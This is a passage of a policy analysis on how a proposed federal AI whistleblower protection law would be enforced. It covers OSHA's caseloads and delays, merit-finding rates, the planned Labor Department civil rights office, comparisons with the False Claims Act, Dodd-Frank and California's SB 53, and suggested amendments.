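OSHA opened an investigation for only about one complaint in four. Many of the others were outside its authority. The agency has revised its online form to redirect people whose complaints belong with another agency, and it expects the change to reduce complaints by about 3 percent in 2026. It has docketed about as many cases as before, which it takes as a sign that the form redirects only complaints outside its authority.

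That is probably true of most of them, but the total would hardly change if the form also turned away a few valid complaints. AI workers' complaints could be among those few if Congress passed the bill and OSHA was slow to update the form, because a complaint about a poorly secured model does not look much like one about a truck or a food plant. If the form sent a worker elsewhere, she should call or write to OSHA at once, because a complaint to the wrong agency may not stop the 90-day period from running.

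In 2025 OSHA formed two "Tiger Teams" to investigate old cases that had piled up in some regions. It aimed to reduce the backlog of its oldest cases by 3 percent and reduced it by 24 percent. But it opened 107 more cases than it closed that year, so the total number of open cases grew.

OSHA expects to complete 2,574 cases in 2026, 21 percent fewer than in 2025. If it does, and opens as many new cases as in 2025, it will end the year with almost 800 more open cases than it started with. But the agency tends to set easy targets. For 2025 it aimed for an average case age of 300 days and achieved 151. The 260-day target for 2026 is therefore better read as a limit than as a forecast, though the average could rise by more than 100 days without exceeding it.

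The budget request gives two figures for whistleblower staff in 2025, 141 in a table labeled as actual staffing and 114 in another table. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by a law firm that advises employers, uses the lower figure and compares it with 145 in 2023. By those figures, OSHA's new cases per whistleblower employee rose from 22 in 2023 to 29 in 2025. With 141 employees, the 2025 figure would be 24. The firm says, based on its own dealings with investigators, that their caseloads are still growing.

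OSHA also planned to publish an AMLA guide for investigators in 2026, five years after that law took effect. The first investigators to handle AI complaints may have to work without a similar guide.

### How long a worker waits for a decision

The average age of OSHA's pending cases fell to 151 days in 2025, from either 184 or 187 the year before (the budget request gives both figures). These figures measure how long open cases had been waiting so far, not how long OSHA takes to decide a case.

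The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose OSHA opened the same number of cases every day. Each row below would produce an average age of 150 days, close to the real figure:

| How long cases take | Average age of open cases | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every case takes 300 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| Half take 60 days and half take 342 | 150 days | 201 days |
| Four in five take 60 days and one in five takes 433 | 150 days | 135 days |

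In the first row, the open cases range from new to 300 days old, so on average they are halfway through. In the other rows, the quick cases close early and the slow ones stay open for months, which raises the average age of the open cases. In the last row, a worker with a complicated case would wait 433 days, even though that row has the shortest average time to a decision.

The average age of open cases can also fall in a year when decisions appear to get slower. When the Tiger Teams closed a two-year-old case, they lowered the average age of the remaining cases but added a two-year wait to the average for cases decided that year.

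The budget request doesn't give an average time to a decision, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of 180 days. OSHA measures the percentage by which it reduces its inventory of open cases, and the 2025 result was minus 7 percent. Since OSHA opened 107 more cases than it closed that year, this probably means that the inventory grew by 7 percent, from about 1,530 cases to about 1,640. OSHA closed about nine cases a day, so it would take roughly 180 days to close that many. This is also a fair estimate of the average time to a decision, because OSHA opened and closed nearly the same number of cases.

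The 180-day estimate falls between the second and third rows of the table. If OSHA's cases follow a similar pattern, many end within a couple of months and the slow ones take about a year or more. A disputed AI case would probably be slow. The estimate covers all 25 laws OSHA enforces, and most cases come under Section 11(c), the workplace safety law. The Department of Labor acknowledges that cases under the other laws may take longer because investigators have to check specialized requirements.

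Two of the cases described earlier were much slower. OSHA took 20 months to investigate the Exxon scientists' complaints and about as long to find for the tugboat captain. Both cases went to federal court, so they are not typical, but the employers fought them hard, as an AI company with a valuable product might. A worker whose employer fights that hard probably won't have OSHA's findings by day 180, let alone a final decision from the Department.

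### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

OSHA might not be the agency that investigates AI complaints. The Trump administration's 2027 budget would leave OSHA only Section 11(c) and move the other 24 whistleblower laws to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. That office would also handle complaints under the AI bill if the Department treated it like its other recent whistleblower laws.

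The administration may be able to move these whistleblower cases to another office without new legislation. Like the bill, these laws make the Secretary of Labor responsible for the cases, and the Secretary then assigns them. The Secretary put the head of OSHA in charge of SOX cases through an order published in the Federal Register (2002). Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that the Secretary can assign enforcement of the whistleblower laws other than Section 11(c) to a different office.

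The new office would have 110 employees and a budget of $35.4 million. Thirty-eight employees would come from OSHA's whistleblower program and 23 from the Department's Civil Rights Center. Besides whistleblower cases, the office would handle discrimination complaints by the Department's staff and check that federal contractors meet their duties toward veterans and people with disabilities.

#### The Department's reasons

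The Department of Labor gives two main reasons for the move. The first is that complaints under laws other than Section 11(c) have distracted OSHA from safety cases and led to "a significant increase in case processing time". These make up about 30 percent of the complaints OSHA receives.

OSHA's own statistics give this argument little support, at least up to 2023. OSHA docketed 1,137 cases under the other laws in fiscal 2018 and 934 in fiscal 2023, a fall of 18 percent. Over the same period, safety cases under Section 11(c) rose by 23 percent, from 1,870 to 2,309. The cases under the other laws may still have become harder.

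The Department's second, stronger reason is that a separate office could more easily hire and train investigators who know the subject matter, such as complex financial laws. This would matter a great deal in AI cases, which are likely to be rare. OSHA docketed only 25 AMLA cases in that law's first three years. If AI complaints came in at the same rate and OSHA spread them among its regions, most investigators would never see one. A central office could give them all to two or three people, who would learn how companies test and release models.

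The plan might not produce such specialists, though. The Department also promises to cross-train the office's employees across its programs, so an investigator could investigate a contractor's hiring of veterans one month and an AI company's security the next. The $35.4 million request covers only salaries and benefits, with nothing for travel or outside experts, although that may only mean that the Department has not worked out the details.

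#### The objections

Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for Democrats on a House committee, told Bloomberg Law that the plan was an exercise in "boxology". He said the Department should give OSHA the money to deal with its backlog. He predicted that "those other cases are going to rot" if the Department moved thousands of cases to a smaller office with less money.

The staffing figures support only part of that warning. Miller's "thousands" fits the number of complaints, but OSHA opens fewer than about a thousand investigations a year under these laws. On the 2023 figures, the 38 employees who moved would have had about 25 new cases each, and the 76 who stayed at OSHA about 30. Conn Maciel Carey also finds that the split roughly matches the workload. The greater danger is that the new office's other duties would take up the investigators' time. The Department has not yet set targets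 for the office, so in its first year there would be no standard for judging whether it was neglecting whistleblower cases.

Hema Steele, a lawyer at the same firm, told Bloomberg Law that many complaints allege violations of both Section 11(c) and another law, which poses a practical problem. Suppose an engineer reports that an AI company has disabled the fire alarms in a server room and left a model's files unprotected. If the company then dismissed her, she could have a Section 11(c) claim at OSHA and an AI claim at the new office. Two investigators might interview the same managers and reach different conclusions. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the Department has not explained how the two offices would share such a case.

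The steps would remain the same for the worker, because the AIR21 procedure is in the statute and applies whichever office investigates. She would still need to know where to send her complaint. If she sent it to the wrong office of the department, she would have a good argument that she had still filed with "the Secretary," but it would be safer to file with the right one. A case under investigation at the time of the move could also lose months if a new investigator took it over.

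#### Where the proposal stands

The administration sent its budget to Congress on 3 April 2026 (NT Lakis, *Proposed FY27 Budget Would Move VEVRAA and Section 503 Enforcement*). On 9 June a House committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a funding bill for the Labor Department (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill, *H.R. 9260* (House of Representatives, 2026), would give OSHA $576.9 million, slightly less than the administration requested (Safety+Health, *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*). It would also abolish the office that now supervises federal contractors, one of several points on which it follows the administration's plan (Bloomberg Government, *House Republicans Eye Major Funding Cut for Labor Department*, 2026).

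The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, and called this a step toward completing the year's funding. So Congress had still not settled the Department's budget.

If Congress refused to fund the new office, the plan would not necessarily end, since the Secretary could still reassign the work among existing offices. Moving the money would be harder because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* calls for agencies to justify any such transfer in detail. For now, an AI worker would still most likely complain to OSHA.

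### How cases ended from 2018 to 2023

OSHA publishes the outcome of its cases under each law. The table adds up six fiscal years, except for AMLA, whose first cases date from 2021:

| | All laws | Section 11(c) | SOX | AIR21 | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 203 (1.1%) | 105 (0.8%) | 9 (1.1%) | 13 (2.7%) | 0 |
| Settled | 4,570 (24%) | 3,443 (27%) | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 3 |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (57%) | 6,966 (54%) | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 11 |
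| Kick-out to court | 325 (1.7%) | 0 | 89 (11%) | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 3,097 (16%) | 2,443 (19%) | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) | 7 |
| Total | 19,003 | 12,957 | 803 | 484 | 21 |

The SOX column is the more useful guide to the AI bill because SOX works much like the bill, and the people who use it are often professionals at large companies. The first column is a poor guide because two-thirds of its cases come from Section 11(c), which has a different legal test and no kick-out. If AI cases followed the SOX pattern, then out of every 100 that OSHA opened, 58 would end in dismissal, 19 in settlement, 11 in a move to court, 10 in withdrawal and 1 in a merit finding.

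AMLA is the law closest to the bill, and OSHA found merit in none of the first 21 AMLA cases. That is too few cases to show much about how often OSHA finds merit. If the rate were the same as in SOX cases, there would be about a 79 percent chance of no merit findings in 21 cases. Even if the rate were one in ten, the chance would be about 11 percent. Twenty-one cases are also too few to show whether double back pay makes employers more willing to settle.

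OSHA's merit findings fell from 44 in 2018 to 23 in 2023, even though it closed about a quarter more cases in 2023. Settlements made up a little under a quarter of closed cases in both years.

A merit finding also doesn't guarantee that the worker wins. OSHA recorded only two merit findings under SOX in fiscal 2023, the year it ordered Exxon to reinstate its two scientists. If OSHA counted their complaints separately, those were the year's only two merit findings, and Exxon never took the scientists back under that order. A worker whose complaint is dismissed can still ask for a hearing and may win there. OSHA's figures don't show whether either outcome was later reversed.

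### Why OSHA finds merit so rarely

#### Strong claims leave early

An employer with damaging evidence in its files has a strong reason to settle before OSHA makes a finding. A merit finding usually brings an order to reinstate the worker immediately, and the worker's lawyer can show it to a jury. A worker with a strong claim and a good lawyer may also prefer to wait until day 180 and go to court. Because OSHA doesn't decide these stronger cases, the ones it does decide are weaker than average.

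This probably explains much of the low merit rate, but it cannot explain the dismissals. Even if OSHA would have found merit in every SOX case that settled or moved to court, those cases and the nine actual merit findings would make up 32 percent of the total, and OSHA would still have dismissed 58 percent. That assumption is generous, because employers also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs.

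The cases that OSHA decided are just as one-sided. Not counting settlements, kick-outs and withdrawals, OSHA ruled for workers in nine SOX cases and against them in 466, so workers won about one case in 53. All of these cases had passed the first screening, and workers needed to show only reasonable cause.

#### Weak claims

Many of the dismissed claims must have been weak. A complaint can pass the screening and still fail once the employer responds. Filing is free and requires no lawyer, so some people will file complaints even though they were fired for reasons unrelated to their reports.

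Complaints sent to the wrong agency are one reason OSHA opens so few investigations, but they have little effect on the merit rate because OSHA turns most of them away before they become docketed cases. The rate would be far below 1 percent if OSHA calculated it from all the complaints it receives.

#### Hurried or inexpert investigations

A merit finding takes more work than a dismissal because OSHA has to give the employer another chance to respond before ordering reinstatement and has to calculate what the worker is owed. An investigator with too many cases might therefore dismiss a borderline complaint that deserved another month of interviews.

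Staff numbers do not fit this explanation neatly, however. In 2023, OSHA had 145 whistleblower employees, more than in any other year from 2022 to 2026, but the fewest merit findings in the table. It also closed more cases that year than in any of the previous five. These totals could mean that the agency was clearing old cases that were never likely to succeed, or that it was working too fast.

In AI cases, investigators' expertise may matter more than their number, because an investigator can easily misread a company's test results. OSHA intends to require investigators to record interviews in all whistleblower cases, which should help a little. A specialist could then listen to what a manager said about a model instead of relying on an investigator's notes.

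#### Narrow readings of the law

OSHA could also dismiss a sound complaint because it reads the statute too narrowly, for example by deciding that a contractor is not a covered worker. This is a particular risk with new laws because they have few precedents, though an ALJ misread even SOX in the Walmart contractor's case. The AI bill has several phrases that are easy to misread in the same way, including "failure to appropriately respond". OSHA's tables do not give the reasons for dismissals, so it is unclear how many cases were decided on the law and how many on the facts.

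The contributing-factor test is supposed to make SOX claims easier to prove than Section 11(c) claims, yet OSHA found merit in 1.1 percent of SOX claims and 0.8 percent of Section 11(c) claims. Among cases it decided, the figures were 1.9 and 1.5 percent. The small gap suggests that the legal test doesn't make a large difference to investigators.

This could happen without any misreading by OSHA. The kick-out removes some of the best SOX cases, and fraud reports may be harder to investigate than reports of a missing guardrail. But the comparison should make supporters of the AI bill cautious, because the bill's favorable burden of proof could help a worker before a judge or jury, or in settlement talks, and still make little difference to what OSHA finds.

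### Settlements and court cases

A worker who gets something at the OSHA stage will most likely get it through a settlement. Under SOX, settlements outnumbered merit findings by 17 to one. OSHA counts both as positive outcomes for the worker, but its tables do not include the amounts. A settlement could be two years' pay, or it could be a few weeks' salary and a neutral reference.

OSHA plans to make settlements easier to reach. The Department of Labor says it will bring its mediation staff into one central team so that every eligible case has access to mediation. That could help an AI worker who mainly wants compensation and a new job, but it would do less for a researcher who wants an official finding that her company punished her for giving a warning, because a settlement ends the case without one.

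Withdrawals, which ended five of the first six AMLA cases, are harder to interpret. Some workers withdraw because they have found a new job or become discouraged, and others may have reached a private agreement with the employer.

The kick-out figures probably understate how many workers go to court, because they cover only cases that left while OSHA was still responsible for them. A worker who objected to OSHA's findings and moved to court while waiting for a hearing, as the Exxon scientists did, would already be in the table as a dismissal or a merit finding. The share of SOX workers who eventually sue must therefore be higher than 11 percent, though the tables do not show by how much.

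AI workers might use the kick-out more often than that. Many are well paid and could afford a lawyer, or could find one who would work for a share of an award that might include doubled stock compensation. Because the field is small, some would also want a public verdict to clear their names.

OSHA's tables do not include the outcomes of these cases in court, so they give no success rate to compare with the one-in-53 record before the agency. Trevor Murray and Sanford Wadler both won SOX verdicts that appeals courts later set aside. Their cases are a poor guide to how often workers win, because cases that produce appeals are unusual and many others settle on confidential terms before trial. A worker deciding at day 180 whether to move her case from the Department to court will have to judge her chances from her own evidence.

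## Other ways to enforce the same right

Congress could let AI workers sue without first going to the Labor Department. Two federal whistleblower laws let workers go straight to court, and so does a California law written for AI companies. A few AI workers could already use one of these laws, and all three show the advantages and disadvantages of a different procedure.

### Federal laws with no agency step

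The False Claims Act protects people who try to stop fraud against the federal government. Under 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), an employee, contractor or agent who suffers retaliation has three years to sue in federal district court. The remedies resemble the bill's: reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer could use this law if her company sold the Defense Department a model with falsified test results and fired her for objecting, but not if the company released a dangerous model to the public without defrauding the government.

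The law is harder on workers in one respect, because it does not include the AIR21 burdens of proof. Several federal appeals courts require the worker to show that she would have kept her job if she had not made her report. If Congress let AI workers sue directly, it would need to write the contributing-factor test into the statute, or many close cases would fail.

The Dodd-Frank Act gives people who report securities violations a similar right to sue directly in federal court, at 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h). The AI bill's six-, three- and ten-year time limits match Dodd-Frank's almost word for word. Under Dodd-Frank, those limits cover the whole claim because workers don't have to file an agency complaint first. The AI bill does require a complaint first, probably within 90 days. This difference may explain why two groups of the bill's supporters misdescribe how long a worker has to act.

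Many workers cannot sue under Dodd-Frank because it protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Digital Realty, a data center company, dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not reported to the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for filing a SOX complaint.

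A similar condition would work badly at AI companies. A researcher who finds a flaw usually first tells her manager, who can often fix it soonest. If she could sue only after going to the government, a careful lawyer would tell her to report to the government before saying anything at work. The bill avoids this by protecting internal reports on the same terms as external ones.

### California's SB 53

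SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can sue for damages, an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The burdens of proof are the same as AIR21's, and they expressly apply in court.

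The early injunction is the most useful part for a dismissed researcher. Under the text published by FindLaw, she can ask a state court for temporary relief as soon as her case is under way. The court "shall" issue appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must also consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence, a harm that a federal judge applying the ordinary test for an injunction might ignore. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

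An appeal does not suspend an injunction under SB 53, and a company that disobeyed it would risk contempt of court. OSHA's reinstatement orders are much weaker. Exxon refused to comply with one for more than 600 days. However, another clause of SB 53 lets the court grant the relief it considers "just and proper". A developer could argue that this allows a judge to refuse an injunction even when the employee has shown reasonable cause, and a judge might agree.

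SB 53 also refers to an "administrative proceeding", so an employee can probably complain to the state's Labor Commissioner instead of suing. Whistleblower Network News' *California Passes Bill with Whistleblower Friendly Anti Retaliation Provisions* describes the commissioner's investigations as typically faster than court, though it gives no figures.

SB 53 probably deters retaliation less than the bill would. Its retaliation section does not double back pay, as the bill would. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig, but these probably do not apply to retaliation because the penalty clause is in the part of the law on safety documents and incident reports. SB 53 also covers fewer people and fewer kinds of report, which is why OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill.

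### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader AI law on 4 June 2026. Section 113(b) of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), repeats the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's enforcement clause almost unchanged, including the Labor Department complaint, AIR21 procedure, 180-day wait, jury right and double back pay. Like the whistleblower bill, it omits a filing deadline.

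The draft could leave some Californians worse off. Section 121 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace state laws on frontier developers. A company could argue that SB 53's retaliation section would be displaced too, since it applies only to frontier developers. An employee could reply that the section regulates employment, and that the draft leaves states free to regulate models after release. If the company won, a safety researcher would gain double back pay but lose the right to ask a judge for her job back within weeks.

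The draft has no immediate prospect of becoming law. In June, Fisher Phillips wrote in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) that it was unlikely to advance before the August recess, and looked ahead to the Congress that begins in 2027.

| | The bill and the Great American AI Act | False Claims Act | Dodd-Frank | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the worker starts | Labor Department | Federal court | Federal court | State court, or probably the Labor Commissioner |
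| Earliest lawsuit | 180 days after the complaint | At once | At once | At once |
| Time to start | Probably 90 days | Three years | Usually three years | Not stated in the section |
| Free investigation of the retaliation | Yes | No | No | Probably, by the Labor Commissioner |
| Link she must prove | Contributing factor, at least before the Department | Often but-for cause | Not stated | Contributing factor |
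| Early return to work | OSHA order, which courts may not enforce | Ordinary injunction | Ordinary injunction | Injunction on reasonable cause |
| Back pay | Double | Double | Double | Ordinary damages |

### The case for starting with an agency

Filing an OSHA complaint is free and does not require a lawyer. This matters more to a contractor who labels training data for an hourly wage than to an engineer with a large equity claim, whose case a lawyer might take for a share of the award. The bill protects the contractor too, but her back pay, even doubled, might be too small to interest a lawyer.

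The agency also gets the employer's explanation early, and the worker normally sees it. In court, a company can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the worker may wait many months for documents. An early explanation is useful even if she later sues, because her case is stronger if the company first blames her performance and later blames a reorganization.

Some workers also get a settlement or a reinstatement order through OSHA long before a jury would hear their case, although the order may be hard to enforce.

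The National Whistleblower Center defends combining an agency complaint with a right to sue. It argues that the Department can decide the whole claim, while the kick-out to federal court protects workers from long delays and lets them put their case to a jury instead of "just a single judge". This is a good argument for offering both routes, but not for making a worker who wants a jury wait six months.

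### The case against requiring it

The wait before a worker can sue can add little to the total length of a case. Sanford Wadler and Trevor Murray each waited more than three years for a verdict, and suing at once would have saved them only a small part of that time. Suing sooner helps most when the worker needs something from the court right away, such as an order that keeps her employed.

The deadline does more harm because a worker who misses it loses the whole claim, as Somers lost his SOX claim. An AI worker would probably have half as much time to file as Somers had.

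Investigators' lack of expertise is a weaker reason to go straight to court, because judges and jurors are generalists too. In court, though, the worker can question the company's engineers under oath and call her own expert. She has to pay that expert in advance and recovers the cost only if she wins.

On balance, AI workers should be able to file complaints with the Labor Department but should not have to do so before suing. AI cases may be as rare as Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA) cases have been, so the usual objection that direct suits would crowd the courts with weak cases is not a serious worry here.

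### What is different about AI work

AI companies can release several models in the 180 days that the bill makes a worker wait. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors by mid-December. By the end of the wait, her employer might have replaced the model she warned about. None of these procedures would let her stop a release, because they protect her job and pay, but an early injunction could at least return her to the company while it was still deciding whether to release the model.

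In court, a judge can largely solve the problem of trade secrets and security-sensitive files by letting only the lawyers and their experts see them. OSHA's process is cheap because a worker can use it without a lawyer, but it handles secrets badly for the same reason, since she could not respond to evidence that only lawyers may see.

Employees paid in equity need a fast remedy as well as a clear one. Stock options often lapse about 90 days after an employee leaves, and a private company may hold a share sale while the dispute continues. A court could order the company to preserve the employee's options or let the employee join the sale, which would be simpler than estimating the loss years later. Whether taking away equity counts as retaliation is a separate question, which Sayidali and colleagues would settle with one sentence in the statute.

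Legal procedure can do least about the small number of leading AI laboratories. A researcher who sues one may want to work for another, and the bill probably does not cover a rival that quietly declines to hire her, so a confidential settlement may be her best protection.

Waiting for a decision can harm a worker on a visa more than the dismissal itself. People on H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. That period ends four months before they can take an undecided complaint to federal court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Secretary of Homeland Security grant such workers permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. A worker would need to make a credible showing of retaliation but would not have to win the case first. The permission would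 tempt some people to file weak complaints, but without it many visa holders could not realistically use the procedure.

### Changes Congress could make

#### A stated filing deadline

The one-line change that would give workers 180 days to complain is inferred from other laws. The best precedent is the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which protects people who report tax fraud and gives them 180 days. An article in the National Law Review presents that law as the model for AI workers, and the National Whistleblower Center also cites it, but neither mentions that the AI bill's deadline is probably 90 days. Whistleblower Network News reports that California extended its deadline for complaints to the Labor Commissioner from six months to a year.

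The change would cost employers little, since they must already be ready to defend a lawsuit for at least three years. Even 180 days would not help a worker who had never heard of the deadline. SB 53 requires developers to post a notice of employees' rights or send employees one every year. A similar notice under the bill, stating the deadline, would prevent some forfeited claims at almost no expense.

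#### An optional suit or a shorter wait

Gitau and colleagues propose letting outside testers sue directly, but only where the Labor Department route "is not appropriate". The parties would probably argue over what "appropriate" means before the court considered the retaliation claim. A simpler and broader clause, inferred from California's approach, would let every covered worker choose between the Department and the court. It would also weaken employers' constitutional objections to the Department's hearings.

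The disadvantage is that some workers would choose badly. A worker who sued immediately would give up the free investigation and the chance of an OSHA reinstatement order.

Congress could keep the agency step but shorten the wait before a worker can sue. The present wait is already at the low end for whistleblower laws. Railroad workers wait 210 days and nuclear workers a year. But the federal age discrimination law requires only 60 days between a complaint to the agency and a lawsuit, and AIR21 also allows 60 days for an investigation. If the wait were that short, many cases would move to court before OSHA had finished with them, and investigators might give AI complaints low priority.

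The food safety law lets a worker sue within 90 days of receiving OSHA's written determination, even if the usual waiting period has not ended. Under a similar clause, an AI worker whose complaint OSHA rejected on day 50 could go directly to court instead of requesting a hearing just to keep her claim alive until day 180.

#### Interim reinstatement by a court

Gitau and colleagues would copy section 98.7 of the California Labor Code, which leaves it to the Labor Commissioner to ask for an injunction. The section's wording on LegiPlex is otherwise close to SB 53's, including the rule that an appeal does not suspend the order. Congress would do better to copy SB 53, which lets the employee ask for one herself. Under section 98.7's approach, she would depend on a busy federal agency to find a lawyer for her case, possibly within days of an AI model's release.

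Gitau and colleagues also cite as a precedent the federal Mine Act, which is more generous to workers because a miner can get temporary reinstatement if the government finds that the complaint is not frivolous. An AI company would object that a judge might return a disloyal employee to its most sensitive systems on weak evidence. The court could address most of that concern by ordering the company to pay her and keep her shares vesting while restricting her access. Congress should also state that courts can enforce OSHA's preliminary orders, which would end a 20-year dispute.

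#### Protected handling of technical evidence

The U.S. Senate bill has no rules on confidential evidence. The draft Great American AI Act has some that Congress could adapt, although they apply to safety audits, not retaliation cases. It lets a developer set "narrowly tailored" security and confidentiality terms for its auditors, who must describe any material limit on what they saw. It also exempts audit files from public records requests.

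If these rules applied to retaliation complaints, a neutral expert could inspect the logs on the company's premises and report to both sides. The worker would learn what the expert found without receiving the files, and the investigator would know if the company had withheld anything. The inspection would add some delay and an expert's fee, which the Department should pay so that the investigation stays free for the worker.

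The bill should also require a company to preserve the version of the model named in a complaint, along with its test records. Companies generally have to keep evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but an engineer clearing storage might delete an old model without thinking of it as evidence. Nobody could then repeat the researcher's tests. This duty and the use of a neutral expert are inferences from the draft's audit rules, not anyone's published proposal for the bill.

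#### Funded specialist staff

The bill provides no money or staff for AI complaints. The administration's planned Office of Civil Rights would cost about $320,000 per employee. At that rate, three AI investigators would cost roughly $1 million a year. A clause in the bill could authorize the money, but Congress would still have to provide it in each year's budget.

Creating a separate office is harder than hiring a few people. Richard Miller, the former congressional labor policy director, told Bloomberg Law that earlier proposals for a whistleblower office outside OSHA had stalled over how to divide the statutes. An easier option would be to use another agency's expertise. The Great American AI Act would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, permanent in law, but would give it no role in retaliation cases. Congress could have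 OSHA send the center the complaints, as OSHA already sends money-laundering complaints to the Treasury. This idea, like the one for dedicated investigators, is an inference from existing practice. Because the center works closely with AI companies, it should advise on technical questions and leave the decision about retaliation to the Labor Department.

#### Stronger deterrents

Gitau and colleagues would presume retaliation when an employer punished a worker within 90 days of her report, unless the employer could rebut the presumption. This would add only a little at the Department, where close timing already gets most complaints past the screening. It could matter more in court, where an employer might use the words "because of" to argue for a but-for test. The draft uses the same words, presuming that the employer acted "because of" the report. The drawback is that a worker who expected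 to lose her job could make a report to gain 90 days of protection.

Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible, with up to one year in prison, or five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would fit that description, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. They expect few prosecutions and rely on the threat of prosecution to deter retaliation. Managers who would not have to pay the company's damages themselves might take that threat seriously, but it could also make witnesses less willing to talk to OSHA.

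Gitau and colleagues propose a different change, which would protect workers who have not yet reported anything. They would add a ban to the bill similar to an SEC rule that, since Dodd-Frank, has forbidden companies to impede reports to the commission, including through confidentiality agreements, even if nobody has been silenced. Sayidali and colleagues say the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But the text Gitau and colleagues propose does not name an agency to look for illegal agreements. The Labor Department's procedure starts with a worker's complaint, and a worker whom such an agreement has scared into silence is unlikely to file one.
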